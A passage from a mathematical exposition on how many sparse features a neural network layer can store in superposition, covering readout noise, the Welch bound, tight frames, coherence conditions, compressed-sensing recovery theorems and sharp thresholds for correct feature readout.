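They found a signal-to-noise ratio of $\sqrt{d/k}$ for $k$ stored symbols, which is about 7 with the example's numbers. The ratio was the same whether the vectors' entries were $\pm 1$, drawn from a bell curve, or complex numbers of random phase, and simulations of all these schemes matched the prediction. Setting many entries to zero did not change the ratio either, because this weakens signal and noise equally.

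White noise added at the readout changes the ratio to $\sqrt{d/(k + \sigma^2)}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance per coordinate divided by the variance per coordinate of one stored vector. Noise as strong as one stored vector therefore lowers the ratio as much as storing one more symbol, as expected from the energy form.

Frady and colleagues also tested whether training could beat random vectors. They used gradient descent to train the encoding and readout vectors of a 1,000-neuron network to recall sequences of random symbols. Its accuracy rose to the level predicted for random vectors and went no higher. Unlike real features, however, the symbols had no regularities for the network to exploit.

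### What the derivation takes for granted

Step 1 requires the directions to have no common mean. If overlaps instead averaged 0.01, less than a third of their typical size, twenty active features at value 1 would shift the readout of an absent feature by 0.2 on average. This shift would exceed the noise of 0.14 and grow in proportion to $k$.

Frady and colleagues state their ratio for any distribution of vector entries, but this seems too general. If the entries had a nonzero mean, the variance of a readout would include a term proportional to $k^2$. The random coding schemes they take from the literature all have mean-zero entries, so their simulations do not test this case.

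Plate's scheme shows how a common mean can arise. He represents a person called Mark as the sum of a vector for "being", one for "person" and one unique to Mark. Any other person's vector shares the first two terms, so two people's vectors overlap by about 2/3 after scaling to length 1. Plate therefore expands every such vector into its random components and applies the variance calculation to those. In a network, too, the law applies at the level where the directions behave as if independent, which need not be the level of named concepts.

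The derivation also requires the active set to be independent of the overlaps. An adversary who chooses the active features based on their overlaps makes the interference grow linearly in $k$, because the chosen overlaps no longer have random signs. The active features can still depend on one another. Vompa's proof allows any joint distribution of their values, provided that it is independent of the dictionary. For example, the variance formula would still hold if "Christmas" and "December" always occurred together, as long as their directions were random draws.

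Training may well break that independence, since a network learns its directions from the same data that determine which features occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes an extreme case in which the feature values are so correlated that they span no more dimensions than the layer has. The interference on a feature can then be proportional to the feature's value, which makes it part of the signal.

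The last assumption, that no single value dominates, matters for the $k$ in $\sqrt{k/d}$ and for the shape of the noise, but the energy form holds without it. In the last row of the table above, 84% of the energy comes from one feature, so the interference is mostly ten times that feature's overlap, and the other terms are too small to cancel much of it. Using $k = 20$ in $\sqrt{k/d}$ would give 0.14, less than half the true figure of 0.34.

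### Why a bell curve fits

The standard deviation alone gives only a loose bound on how often large errors occur. In the example, a reading of 0.5 for an absent feature is 3.5 standard deviations from the true value. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with finite variance, limits errors of at least this size, positive or negative, to 8% of readings. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance of a reading above 0.5 is about one in 5,000.

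The bell curve that Cai and colleagues found for single overlaps comes from the exact density of the angle between two random directions. If $\varphi$ is the angle's deviation from 90 degrees, in radians, the density is proportional to $\cos^{d-2}\varphi$, and for the small deviations that matter

$$\cos^{d-2}\varphi \approx e^{-(d-2)\varphi^2/2}$$

which is a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d-2}$. They find the match already very close at $d = 5$. For small deviations the overlap is almost equal to $\varphi$, so it has nearly the same distribution. Adding up independent terms of this kind keeps the bell shape, and the noise is therefore close to normal even when only one or two features interfere.

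Frady and colleagues get the same curve by splitting the sum differently, treating a projection as a sum over the $d$ coordinates of the products $(a_i)_c\,h_c$. For independent random entries with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, each product has mean 0 and variance $k/d^2$, so the variance of the sum is $k/d$. In the example, the central limit theorem then applies to a sum of 1,000 terms instead of 20. This explains why the distribution of the individual entries matters so little. Even entries of $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, which are far from normally distributed, give approximately normal sums when a thousand products are added.

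A fixed dictionary with only a few different sizes of overlap does not have this advantage. The bell shape must then come from the number of active features, and a dominant value can spoil it. Lindeberg's version of the central limit theorem, which Vompa cites, requires that no single term account for a sizeable share of the variance.

Approximate agreement near the centre of the curve would not be enough, because errors come from the tails. Vompa handles the tails with a proof that involves no approximation. For a random unit direction, the even moments of an overlap are

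$$\mathbb{E}[U^{2r}] = \frac{1 \cdot 3 \cdots (2r-1)}{d(d+2)\cdots(d+2r-2)}$$

A bell curve with variance $1/d$ has the same numerators, with $d^r$ in the denominator. Every moment of the overlap is therefore at most as large as the corresponding moment of the bell curve. Vompa puts these moments into the power series of $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda U}]$ and finds that it is at most $e^{\lambda^2/2d}$. The corresponding averages for independent overlaps multiply, and with $k$ interfering features of size at most 1 this leads to

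$$\Pr(|I| \geq t) \leq 2e^{-dt^2/2k}$$

For $t = 0.5$ in the example, the bound is 0.4%. The bell curve gives 0.04% for the same two-sided event, so the bound is about ten times too large here, but it has the right exponent and holds at every distance from the centre.

Vompa also checked the bell-curve estimate by simulation, with 40,000 trials for each of many combinations of $k$, $m$, $d$ and tolerance. The estimated failure rate for the whole set of readouts approached the observed rate as failures became rare. This held for dictionaries built from random signs, a bell curve or the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, with the vectors rescaled to unit length. The comparison uses only settings with at least 100 observed failures, so it doesn't cover failure rates below 0.25%.

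Li and colleagues have a theorem about rarer failures of their conjunction readout. Its probe, $a_i + a_j$, is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as a single direction, so its noise has a variance of about $2k/d$. When one of the two features is active, an error requires the noise to exceed 1/2. If the noise follows a bell curve, the logarithm of that probability is roughly $-d/(16k)$. They prove that the same exponent holds to leading order for a wide class of entry distributions, if $k$ grows and $d$ grows faster still. The entries must be independent, with mean 0, equal variance and tails no heavier than those of a bell curve. The size of the correction depends on the distribution, so for a given layer the theorem supports the exponent more than the exact probability.

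### The exact law for Gaussian dictionaries

For a Gaussian dictionary whose entries have variance $1/d$, no approximation is necessary. Li and colleagues derive the exact joint distribution of all $m$ readouts for an input with $k$ active features at value 1. Directions of this kind have lengths close to 1, but not exactly 1. Write $A_i$ for the readout of an active feature and $B_j$ for that of an inactive one. Jointly, the readouts have the same distribution as

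$$A_i = H + \sigma\,(Z_i - \bar{Z}), \qquad B_j = \sigma\,W_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{kH}{d}}$$

The $Z_i$ and $W_j$ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\bar{Z}$ is the average of the $k$ values $Z_i$. $H$ is the squared length of the activation divided by $k$. It is independent of the $Z_i$ and $W_j$ and has mean 1 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2/d}$, which is 0.045 in the example.

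The formula for inactive features makes the earlier geometric argument exact. The activation doesn't depend on the directions of inactive features, so once the activation is fixed, its projections on those directions are independent draws from a normal distribution. The standard deviation $\sigma$ is the activation's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. All inactive readouts share the same $\sigma$, so a longer activation makes them all noisier. In the example, $\sigma$ varies by only about 2% around 0.14, so the inactive readouts can be treated as independent for most purposes.

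Active readouts are tied together because the active directions add up to the activation. Their readouts must therefore add up to the projection of the activation on itself, which is its squared length, $kH$:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \langle a_i, h \rangle = \langle h, h \rangle = kH$$

The average active readout is exactly $H$, so the deviations from it must sum to zero. Subtracting $\bar{Z}$ ensures that they do. To prove the law, Li and colleagues split each active direction into an equal share of the activation, $h/k$, and a remainder independent of $h$. The identity is the noise-free case of lemmas that Andrew Barron and Antony Joseph had proved for error-correcting codes built from sums of random vectors.

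Averaged over $H$, an active readout has mean 1 and variance $(k+1)/d$. Interference from the other active features contributes $(k-1)/d$ of this variance, as in the unit-length calculation. The other $2/d$ comes from variation in the length of the feature's own direction, which changes the feature's contribution to its own readout. In the example the standard deviation is 0.145, compared with 0.138 for unit-length directions.

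The readouts of two active features have a covariance of $1/d$ because both contain the overlap between the two features' directions. Their correlation is therefore $1/(k+1)$, or about 0.05 in the example. This correlation matters only when very few features are active. Vompa notes that when just two features are active, with equal values and unit-length directions, their overlap adds the same error to both readouts.

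The exact law also saves much computation. Simulating one input to the example layer directly requires a dictionary of 100 million random entries, while the law requires one draw of $H$, 20 values $Z_i$ and 99,980 values $W_j$. Li and colleagues reduce this further by sampling only the most extreme inactive readouts. This lets them simulate cases with $k = 1{,}024$ and as many as $1{,}024^{64}$ features, where the dictionary would be too large for any computer to store.

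But each such draw represents one input read from a new random dictionary, while a layer uses the same directions for every input. If a feature's direction happens to have unusually large overlaps with many others, its readout noise will exceed 0.14 on input after input. Averaging over dictionaries hides this.

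## Which properties of a fixed dictionary set the noise

We find the noise for one particular feature of a trained network by holding the dictionary fixed and letting the inputs vary. We assume each feature is active with probability $k/m$, independently of the others, and has the value 1 when active. In the running example, this probability is 0.0002. The number of active features then varies around an average of 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

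The interference on an absent feature $i$ is

$$I_i = \sum_{j \neq i} b_j\, g_{ij}$$

where $g_{ij} = \langle a_i, a_j \rangle$ is the overlap of the two directions, and $b_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. The overlaps are now fixed numbers, and only the $b_j$ are random.

### Mean, variance and tail

Each $b_j$ averages $k/m$, so the mean of the interference is

$$\mathbb{E}[I_i] = \frac{k}{m}\sum_{j \neq i} g_{ij} \approx k\nu_i, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_{ij}$$

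If a feature's positive and negative overlaps balance, $\nu_i$ is close to 0. Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2009) introduced the term average coherence in *Model Selection* for the largest absolute value of these means, $\nu = \max_i |\nu_i|$. Interference therefore shifts a feature's average reading by at most about $k\nu$.

The variance of $b_j$ is almost exactly $k/m$ when features are sparse, and the variances of independent terms add up:

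$$\mathrm{Var}(I_i) \approx \frac{k}{m}\sum_{j \neq i} g_{ij}^2$$

This is $k$ times the feature's mean-square overlap with the others. The signs of the overlaps make no difference to it.

The mean and variance do not determine how often a reading is far off. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent terms, also uses the largest possible size of a single term, which here is at most $\mu$. With $v$ for the variance of $I_i$,

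$$\Pr\big(I_i - \mathbb{E}[I_i] \geq t\big) \leq \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2v + \tfrac{2}{3}\mu t}\right)$$

The term $2v$ dominates the denominator when the error $t$ is small, so the bound falls off like a bell curve. For large $t$ the other term dominates, and the bound falls off more slowly, as $e^{-3t/2\mu}$. So average coherence limits the mean, the mean-square overlap sets the variance, and worst-case coherence limits the far tail.

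### A floor under the mean-square overlap

A short argument from the rank and trace of a matrix shows how small the mean-square overlap can be. Let $G$ be the $m \times m$ matrix of all overlaps, with ones on its diagonal. Its rank is at most $d$, because the directions are $d$-dimensional, so at most $d$ of its eigenvalues are nonzero. Call these $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$. Their sum is the trace of $G$, which is $m$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

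$$m^2 = \Big(\sum_{c=1}^{d} \lambda_c\Big)^2 \leq d \sum_{c=1}^{d} \lambda_c^2 = d \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}^2$$

The last step holds because the squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries. The diagonal contributes $m$ to that sum. Subtracting it and dividing by the number of ordered pairs gives

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} g_{ij}^2 \geq \frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}$$

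*Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (Mixon, 2012) presents this argument and derives the Welch bound from it. The largest squared overlap cannot be below the average, so the square root of the right-hand side is the lower limit on $\mu$. In the example, the average squared overlap must be at least 0.00099, and random directions average 0.001, only 1% above that minimum.

The floor also applies to other probes. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove the same inequality for any linear readout in which each probe responds to its own feature with strength exactly 1. Their proof again uses only the rank and the trace. Without the condition on strength, shrinking the probes would be enough to get below the floor. In the plane of three colours, for instance, multiplying the probes by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 cuts every response to another colour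 to 1/20 or less, below the Welch bound of 1/2. But this shrinks the signal by the same factors, and rescaling each probe to full strength brings the interference back to 1/2.

The floor applies to the average over all features, and individual features can be far from it. Suppose half of the 100,000 features share 100 dimensions and the other half share the remaining 900, with the directions spread evenly within each part. Each feature's squared overlaps then add up to 499 in the 100-dimensional part and about 55 in the 900-dimensional part, so the readout noise is 0.32 in the first and 0.10 in the second.

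A unit-norm tight frame rules out such differences. This is a dictionary of unit vectors that covers all directions equally, in the sense that for every vector $h$

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \langle a_j, h \rangle^2 = \frac{m}{d}\,\lVert h \rVert^2$$

One hundred sets of 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, placed side by side, form such a frame. So do the three colours. To find a feature's squared overlaps, put $h = a_i$. The left-hand side then includes the feature's overlap with itself, which is 1, so the others add up to

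$$\sum_{j \neq i} g_{ij}^2 = \frac{m}{d} - 1$$

In the example this is 99 for every feature. Multiplying by $k/m$ gives a variance of $k/d - k/m$, or 0.0198, so the readout noise is 0.14. Random directions give the same noise, although this dictionary is not random.

Tight frames are also the dictionaries that reach the mean-square floor, because the Cauchy–Schwarz step is an equality only when the $d$ eigenvalues are equal. For a given feature, Borobia and colleagues consider all linear probes that read it at full strength and calculate the smallest total squared response to the other features. In a unit-norm tight frame this minimum is also $m/d - 1$, so no linear readout improves on plain projection by this measure.

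Random dictionaries are nearly tight. Each feature has 99,999 squared overlaps with the other features. These are nearly independent and average 0.001, so their sum is 100, give or take about 0.45. The largest sum among the 100,000 features is only about 102. The noise therefore differs between features by only about 2%, and a random dictionary has hardly any persistently noisy features.

For other dictionaries, let $B$ be the largest value of $\sum_j \langle a_j, h \rangle^2$ over all vectors $h$ of length 1, so that $\sqrt{B}$ is the spectral norm of the matrix of directions. Each feature's variance is at most $kB/m$. $B$ is at least $m/d$, with equality exactly when the dictionary is a tight frame.

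### How large the largest overlap may be

A tight frame can still be useless. For example, 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions could each represent 100 different features. Each feature then coincides with 99 others and is perpendicular to the rest, so its squared overlaps add up to 99, as a tight frame requires. The variance of its reading when absent is 0.0198. But that reading is exactly 0 on 98% of inputs and 1 on nearly all the others, because one of the 99 features with the same direction is active. The standard deviation of 0.14 is correct but gives almost no information about these errors.

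The missing condition is a limit on $\mu$, and Bernstein's inequality shows how strict it has to be. Suppose every absent feature must stay below 1/2, with a total failure probability of at most $\delta$. It is enough for each reading to fail with probability at most $\delta/m$, so write $L = \ln(m/\delta)$ and require the exponent in the bound to be at least $L$. Ignoring the mean, which needs its own condition, set $t = 1/2$ and give each of the two terms in the denominator half of the available room. This leads to

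$$\frac{k}{d} \leq \frac{1}{16L}, \qquad \mu \leq \frac{3}{8L}$$

for a tight frame. The limit on $\mu$ is a constant divided by a logarithm of $m$, and it does not contain $k$. By contrast, the guarantee for every active set required $\mu$ to be below $1/(2k)$.

If no overlap exceeds $\mu$, raising an absent feature's readout to 1/2 takes at least $1/(2\mu)$ active features with overlaps of the right sign. An adversary can activate them deliberately, but on random inputs that many strongly overlapping features must be active together by chance, and the probability of this falls roughly exponentially with their number. When $\mu$ is a small constant divided by $\ln m$, the number needed is a multiple of $\ln m$, which is enough to make the probability smaller than $1/m$.

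The gain depends on the size of the layer. With a million dimensions, 100 million random directions and $\delta$ = 1%, the limit on $\mu$ is 0.016. The dictionary's $\mu$ is about 0.009, and the conditions allow about 2,700 active features, compared with 58 under the guarantee for every active set.

In the example layer, on the other hand, the limit on $\mu$ is 0.023, which is below the Welch bound, so no dictionary of that shape meets the condition. The proof is at fault here, more than the layer. Bernstein's inequality has to allow for the possibility that all of a feature's variance comes from overlaps of size $\mu$, whereas in a random dictionary hardly any overlaps are that large. For the random dictionary, with $v = 0.02$ and $\mu = 0.21$, it bounds the chance of a reading above 1/2 by 10%. Adding up bell curves over the varying number of active features gives about one in 2,800. (With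 exactly 20 active features, the figure was one in 5,000. Inputs with unusually many active features account for the difference.)

### When the overlaps lean to one side

The mean interference is harmless as long as positive and negative overlaps nearly balance, as they do in a random dictionary. The mean overlap of one feature with all the others is typically about $1/\sqrt{md}$, or 0.0001 in the example. The largest mean overlap for any feature is about 0.0004, which shifts a reading by less than 0.01.

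Suppose instead that all feature directions share a component. Let $u$ be a unit vector, and let

$$a_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,u + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,c_j$$

where the $c_j$ are unit vectors perpendicular to $u$ that point evenly in all the remaining directions. Two features then overlap by $\rho$ on average. With $k$ active features at value 1, this common mean shifts every absent feature's reading by about $k\rho$.

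This shift exceeds the ordinary noise when $k\rho > \sqrt{k/d}$, which means when

$$\rho > \frac{1}{\sqrt{kd}}$$

In the example, the limit on $\rho$ is 0.007, less than a quarter of the typical overlap between two random directions, so it would be hard to notice in any single pair. At $\rho = 0.025$, still below the typical overlap, the average reading of an absent feature is 0.5.

A component shared by all the feature directions is much easier to see in their average. For random directions, this average has length about $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.003. With a shared component, its length is about $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 0.084 when the shift equals the noise.

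Subtracting a constant from every readout, as a neuron's bias does, removes the shift if the number of active features is the same for every input. With $\rho = 0.025$ and a bias of $-0.5$, the readouts of absent features average 0 on inputs with 20 active features, 0.5 on inputs with 40, and $-0.25$ on inputs with 10. Even when features are active independently, the number of active features varies enough to raise the noise from 0.14 to 0.18.

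A tight frame limits the size of a component that all directions share equally. Putting $h = u$ in the definition gives $m\rho = m/d$, so $\rho = 1/d$ and the shift is 0.02. But the reading of a single feature can shift much more. If the feature's direction is $u$, it overlaps each of the others by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, always with the same sign. Its squared overlaps still add up to 99, but its reading shifts by $k/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.63. Average coherence takes the maximum over features because of cases like this.

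Reversing some of the directions can lower average coherence without changing $\mu$ or the variances, because replacing $a_j$ by $-a_j$ changes the signs of its overlaps but not their sizes. Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon (2011), in *Two are better than one*, use this in an algorithm that repairs dictionaries whose average coherence is too high. In the example with a shared component, reversing a random half of the directions would make the average overlap nearly zero.

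If active features are equally likely to have positive or negative values, the mean interference is zero for any $\nu$. The mathematical results on random active sets differ mainly in whether they assume random signs or limit $\nu$.

### Theorems for random active sets

Statisticians and signal-processing researchers worked out most of this theory between 2008 and 2011. In their standard model, they fix the dictionary and draw the active set uniformly from all sets of $k$ features. This is almost the same as activating each feature independently, except that the number of active features, $k$, is constant.

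A theorem of Joel Tropp from 2008 is the basis for much of the later work. In the form that Eldar and Rauhut (2009), in *Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation*, use, it considers the matrix $G_S$ of overlaps within a random active set $S$ of at least four features. If

$$\sqrt{228\,\mu^2 k \ln(1/\varepsilon)} + \frac{kB}{m} \leq 0.78\,\delta$$

then, with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, every eigenvalue of $G_S$ is within $\delta$ of 1. (The constants are rounded.) The active directions are then close to perpendicular as a group, so a decoder that already knows which features are active can recover their values by least squares. The theorem makes no assumption about those values. *Restricted isometry property of random subdictionaries* (2015) also works with worst-case coherence, together with a mean-square coherence.

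Finding the active set is harder, and for $\ell_1$ minimisation the signs of the values then matter. The decoder succeeds if, for every absent feature $l$,

$$\Big|\sum_{j \in S} \mathrm{sgn}(x_j)\, w_j\Big| < 1$$

where the $w_j$ are the coefficients of the best approximation to $a_l$ by the active directions. This is again an interference sum, with the signs of the feature values in place of the values. Eldar and Rauhut compare two ways of controlling it. For arbitrary signs, the absolute values of the $w_j$ must add up to less than 1. For random signs, it is enough to keep the square root of their summed squares small, because the terms then partly cancel. If the $w_j$ are all the same size, the first quantity is $\sqrt{k}$ times the second.

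Eldar and Rauhut show that $\ell_1$ minimisation succeeds with high probability under conditions like Tropp's when the values on the active set, and therefore their signs, are random. They mainly study several activations that share one active set. In that setting, if the dictionary is a unit-norm tight frame with $\mu$ near the Welch bound, $k$ can grow in proportion to $d$, and the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of activations.

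In *Probabilistic Recovery Guarantees for Sparsely Corrupted Signals*, Pope, Bracher and Studer (2012) consider a signal with two parts, each with its own dictionary. For $\ell_1$ minimisation, they assume random phases, the complex counterpart of random signs, only in a part whose active set the decoder does not know.

Candès and Plan (2008), in *Near-ideal model selection by $\ell_1$ minimization*, allow for noise in the activation. They analyse the lasso, an estimator that balances the fit to the activation against the sum of absolute feature values. Their conditions are

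$$\mu \leq \frac{A_0}{\ln m}, \qquad \frac{kB}{m} \leq \frac{c_0}{\ln m}$$

with unspecified constants $A_0$ and $c_0$. Apart from the constants, these are the two conditions that came from Bernstein's inequality. The signs of the active values must be independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, but their sizes are arbitrary. If every active value is also large enough compared with the noise, the lasso finds exactly the right active set with high probability.

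Candès and Plan also show that randomness and the limit on $\mu$ are both needed. To show that randomness is needed, they use a dictionary of spikes and sinusoids in 256 dimensions, whose largest overlap is only 0.09. A constant signal can be represented exactly with 24 active features, but the lasso selects 256. To show that the limit on $\mu$ is needed, they arrange $n$ directions in $n/2$ nearly parallel pairs, with different pairs at right angles, and activate about $2\sqrt{n}$ features with random signs. On average, one pair then has both members active with opposite signs, and the chance of at least one such pair approaches 63% as $n$ grows. The contributions of the two members nearly cancel, so the lasso can miss both. In this dictionary $B$ is below 2, so the variance condition holds easily.

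Random signs are a poor assumption for features that are either absent or positive, including those of the running example. Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010), in *Why Gabor Frames?*, point out that the lasso results then give no guarantee beyond about $\sqrt{d}$ active features. Their own theorem allows arbitrary values, and it concerns the simplest decoder: project the activation on every direction, and declare a feature active if the size of its projection exceeds a cut-off. The dictionary must satisfy

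$$\mu \leq \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{2\ln m}}, \qquad \nu \leq \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and every active value must be large compared with $\mu \lVert x \rVert \sqrt{\ln m}$. For equal values, this last requirement means that $k\mu^2 \ln m$ must be below a small constant. The method then finds the exact active set with probability at least $1 - 6/m$, provided the noise is also small enough. When some active values are too weak, it misses only weak ones and still reports no absent feature.

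The proof in the 2009 paper shows how the limit on $\nu$ replaces random signs. Bajwa and colleagues fix the list of values and place it on a random set of features. The mean interference is at most $\sqrt{k}\,\nu\lVert x \rVert$. They then reveal the active features one at a time and bound how much each one can change the expected interference. This bound uses only $\mu$, so it treats every overlap as if it were the largest. The resulting noise level is about $\mu\lVert x \rVert$ instead of $\lVert x \rVert/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.94 instead of 0.14 in the random example dictionary.

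For dictionaries near the Welch bound this costs little, but for random ones it costs a logarithm:

| Result | Feature values | Active features allowed, $\mu \approx 1/\sqrt{d}$ | Active features allowed, random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropp | arbitrary, but active set known | $d/\ln m$ | $d/(\ln m)^2$ |
| Eldar and Rauhut, one activation | random | $d/\ln m$ | $d/(\ln m)^2$ |
| Candès and Plan | random signs, arbitrary sizes | $d/\ln m$ | $d/\ln m$ |
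| Bajwa and colleagues | arbitrary, but of similar size | $d/\ln m$ | $d/(\ln m)^2$ |

The entries omit constant factors and assume that $d$ is large enough for each theorem to apply and that the tolerated failure probability is about $1/m$. The small-$\mu$ column also assumes a nearly tight frame and, for the last row, small average coherence.

The Alltop Gabor frame is one concrete dictionary with $\mu = 1/\sqrt{d}$. It exists for any prime $d$ of at least 5 and consists of all time and frequency shifts of a single complex-valued sequence. With $d = 997$, it contains 994,009 directions.

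None of these theorems gives a useful number for the example layer. The first condition in *Why Gabor Frames?* would require $\mu$ below 0.021, which is less than the Welch bound allows. Based on their simulations, Bajwa and colleagues describe one constant in their cut-off as somewhat conservative. Candès and Plan call their condition on $\mu$ mild for random dictionaries unless $d$ is as small as $(\ln m)^3$, which they consider ridiculously small. In the example, $(\ln m)^3$ is about 1,500, more than the layer's 1,000 dimensions.

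"Arbitrary values" also has a limited meaning in these results. *Two are better than one* stresses that the values are fixed before the positions are drawn at random. For any list of values, most placements work, but which ones fail can depend on the list. An adversary who saw the active set before choosing the values might still find a bad combination.

*Where is Randomness Needed to Break the Square-Root Bottleneck?* (2010) gives conditions under which a dictionary with $\mu$ near $1/\sqrt{d}$ allows on the order of $d/\ln m$ active features with less randomness. The main requirement is a large group of directions whose overlaps with one another are much smaller than $\mu$, of order $(\ln m)/d$.

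The assumption that all features are equally likely to be active is probably the least realistic. Candès and Plan mention images, where the large coefficients tend to sit at low frequencies. If feature $j$ is active with its own probability $p_j$, the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(I_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_j(1-p_j)\,g_{ij}^2$$

so overlaps with common features count for more than overlaps with rare ones. A network could exploit this. Ten features that are each active on half of all inputs would supply a quarter of the active features in the example, and giving them ten dimensions of their own would remove their interference at the cost of 1% of the layer's width. The mean-square overlap over all pairs would hardly register the change, because it weights a feature active on half of all inputs the same as one that almost never occurs.

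## From noise in one readout to the number of usable features

Noise of 0.14 is small compared with an active feature's value of 1. With a cut-off at 1/2, a given absent feature is declared present (a false positive) on only about one input in 5,000. But the example layer has 99,980 absent features on every input, each with its own readout of the same activation, so on average about 20 of these readouts cross the cut-off. About 40 features are then declared present, and half of them are false positives.

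This is hard to see from the share of correct readouts, because 20 errors among 100,000 readouts leave 99.98% correct. Li and colleagues prove that, with a fixed cut-off, the expected share of errors goes to zero as $d/k$ grows without limit, however large $m$ is. The number of features matters when we count errors per input instead of averaging over readouts.

### The largest of many noise values

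Among $n$ independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected number above $t\sigma$ is roughly $n e^{-t^2/2}$. This falls to 1 at $t = \sqrt{2\ln n}$, so the largest draw is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The factor $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ grows slowly, from 4.8 for 100,000 draws to 5.3 for a million and 6.1 for a hundred million.

By the exact law for Gaussian dictionaries, the readouts of absent features behave almost like $m-k$ independent draws with $\sigma = \sqrt{k/d}$. All of them stay below 1/2 when

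$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}\,\sqrt{2\ln(m-k)} < \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad d > 8k\ln(m-k)$$

So the number of dimensions must be of order $k \log m$. The example would need about 1,840 dimensions, and it has 1,000.

For a random dictionary, a guarantee that covers every active set needs about $16k^2\ln m$ dimensions, or 74,000 in the example, because the bound multiplies the largest overlap by $k$. For an ordinary input, we can add the actual overlaps for each feature and then take the largest of the $m$ sums. This reduces the number of dimensions needed by a factor of $2k$, or 40 in the example.

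### Where to put the cut-off

At 1/2, nearly all the errors are false positives. Misses, which are active features that read below the cut-off, occur only about 0.003 times per input, because the noise is nearly the same but there are only 20 active features. Raising the cut-off exchanges many false positives for a few misses. For the example layer, the bell curve gives these expected numbers:

| Cut-off | False positives per input | Misses per input |
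|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.0008 | 1.5 |

A cut-off of 1/2 is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean reading of an absent feature, and a cut-off of 0.7 is 4.9 above it. Raising the cut-off from 1/2 to 0.7 makes false positives about 550 times rarer, because the tail of the bell curve falls steeply over that range. It also makes misses about 100 times more common, but misses are very rare at a cut-off of 1/2.

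The total is smallest where a slight increase in the cut-off would add as many misses as it removes false positives. If both kinds of reading have the same standard deviation, this happens at

$$\theta = \frac{1}{2} + \sigma^2 \ln\frac{m-k}{k}$$

which is 0.67 in the example. *Revisiting Marginal Regression* (2009) gives an equivalent formula, with the added condition that the cut-off never exceeds the value of an active feature. If half of all features were active, the logarithm would be zero and the best cut-off would be 1/2. Here absent features outnumber active ones by 5,000 to 1, so a reading has to be much closer to 1 before the feature is more likely present than absent.

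### The sharp threshold

A cut-off makes no errors on an input if it lies above every absent feature's reading and below every active feature's. In the example, the largest reading among the absent features is typically about 0.62, and the smallest among the active ones is about 0.74. A cut-off of 1/2 is therefore too low on most inputs, but a higher one would usually separate the two groups.

In general, the absent features reach up to about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(m-k)}$, and the active ones reach down to about $1 - \sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$. A gap remains if

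$$d > k\left(\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln(m-k)}\right)^2$$

Li and colleagues prove that this is a sharp threshold for Gaussian dictionaries and random active sets, in the limit where $k$ and $m/k$ both grow. If $d$ exceeds the right-hand side by any fixed percentage, the expected number of errors per input goes to zero with the best cut-off. If $d$ falls short by any fixed percentage, projection fails with any cut-off shared by all features. Giving each feature its own probe and cut-off, based on its direction, does not help, because the expected number of errors still grows without limit.

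With the cut-off fixed at 1/2, their sharp threshold is $8k\ln(m-k)$, the condition derived above. For plain feature readout, neither threshold changes if one requires only the probability of any error to vanish, rather than the expected number of errors. The two requirements can differ for gates computed from several features.

The best cut-off in their theorem is the middle of the gap:

$$\theta = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{2\ln(m-k)} - \sqrt{2\ln k}\right)$$

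In the example, this is again 0.67. The better cut-off saves a larger share of the dimensions when active features are rarer. When $\ln k$ is negligible beside $\ln m$, the requirement falls from $8k\ln m$ to $2k\ln m$, a factor of four. When $m = k^4$, it falls from $32k\ln k$ to $18k\ln k$. When $\ln k$ is nearly as large as $\ln m$, it hardly falls at all, because the extremes among the active features are then almost as large as those among the absent ones. In the example, it falls from 1,840 dimensions to about 1,050.

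### How far to trust a first-order formula

The example layer has 1,000 dimensions, slightly fewer than the 1,050 that the sharp threshold requires. With a cut-off at 0.67, it still makes only about 0.28 errors per input and reads all 100,000 features correctly on about three inputs in four.

The discrepancy arises because $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ overstates the largest of $n$ draws at realistic sizes. The largest of 20 draws averages 1.9 standard deviations, but the formula gives 2.4. For 100,000 draws, the average is 4.4 and the formula gives 4.8. Li and colleagues therefore also use exact quantiles of the bell curve, which give a threshold of about 700 dimensions for the example.

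Their simulations show the same effect in much larger cases. With $k = 1{,}024$ and $m = 1{,}024^4$, the first-order formula gives about 128,000 dimensions, but feature recovery starts to succeed near 107,000. At 164,000 dimensions, the smallest number in that simulation, recovery succeeded on 4,056 of 4,096 draws.

Li and colleagues also stress that a first-order threshold marks the centre of a transition and is not a suitable operating point for a layer. By the bell-curve estimate, the example layer can read every feature correctly on 99% of inputs only when 13 or fewer features are active, or 9 or fewer if the cut-off is 1/2.

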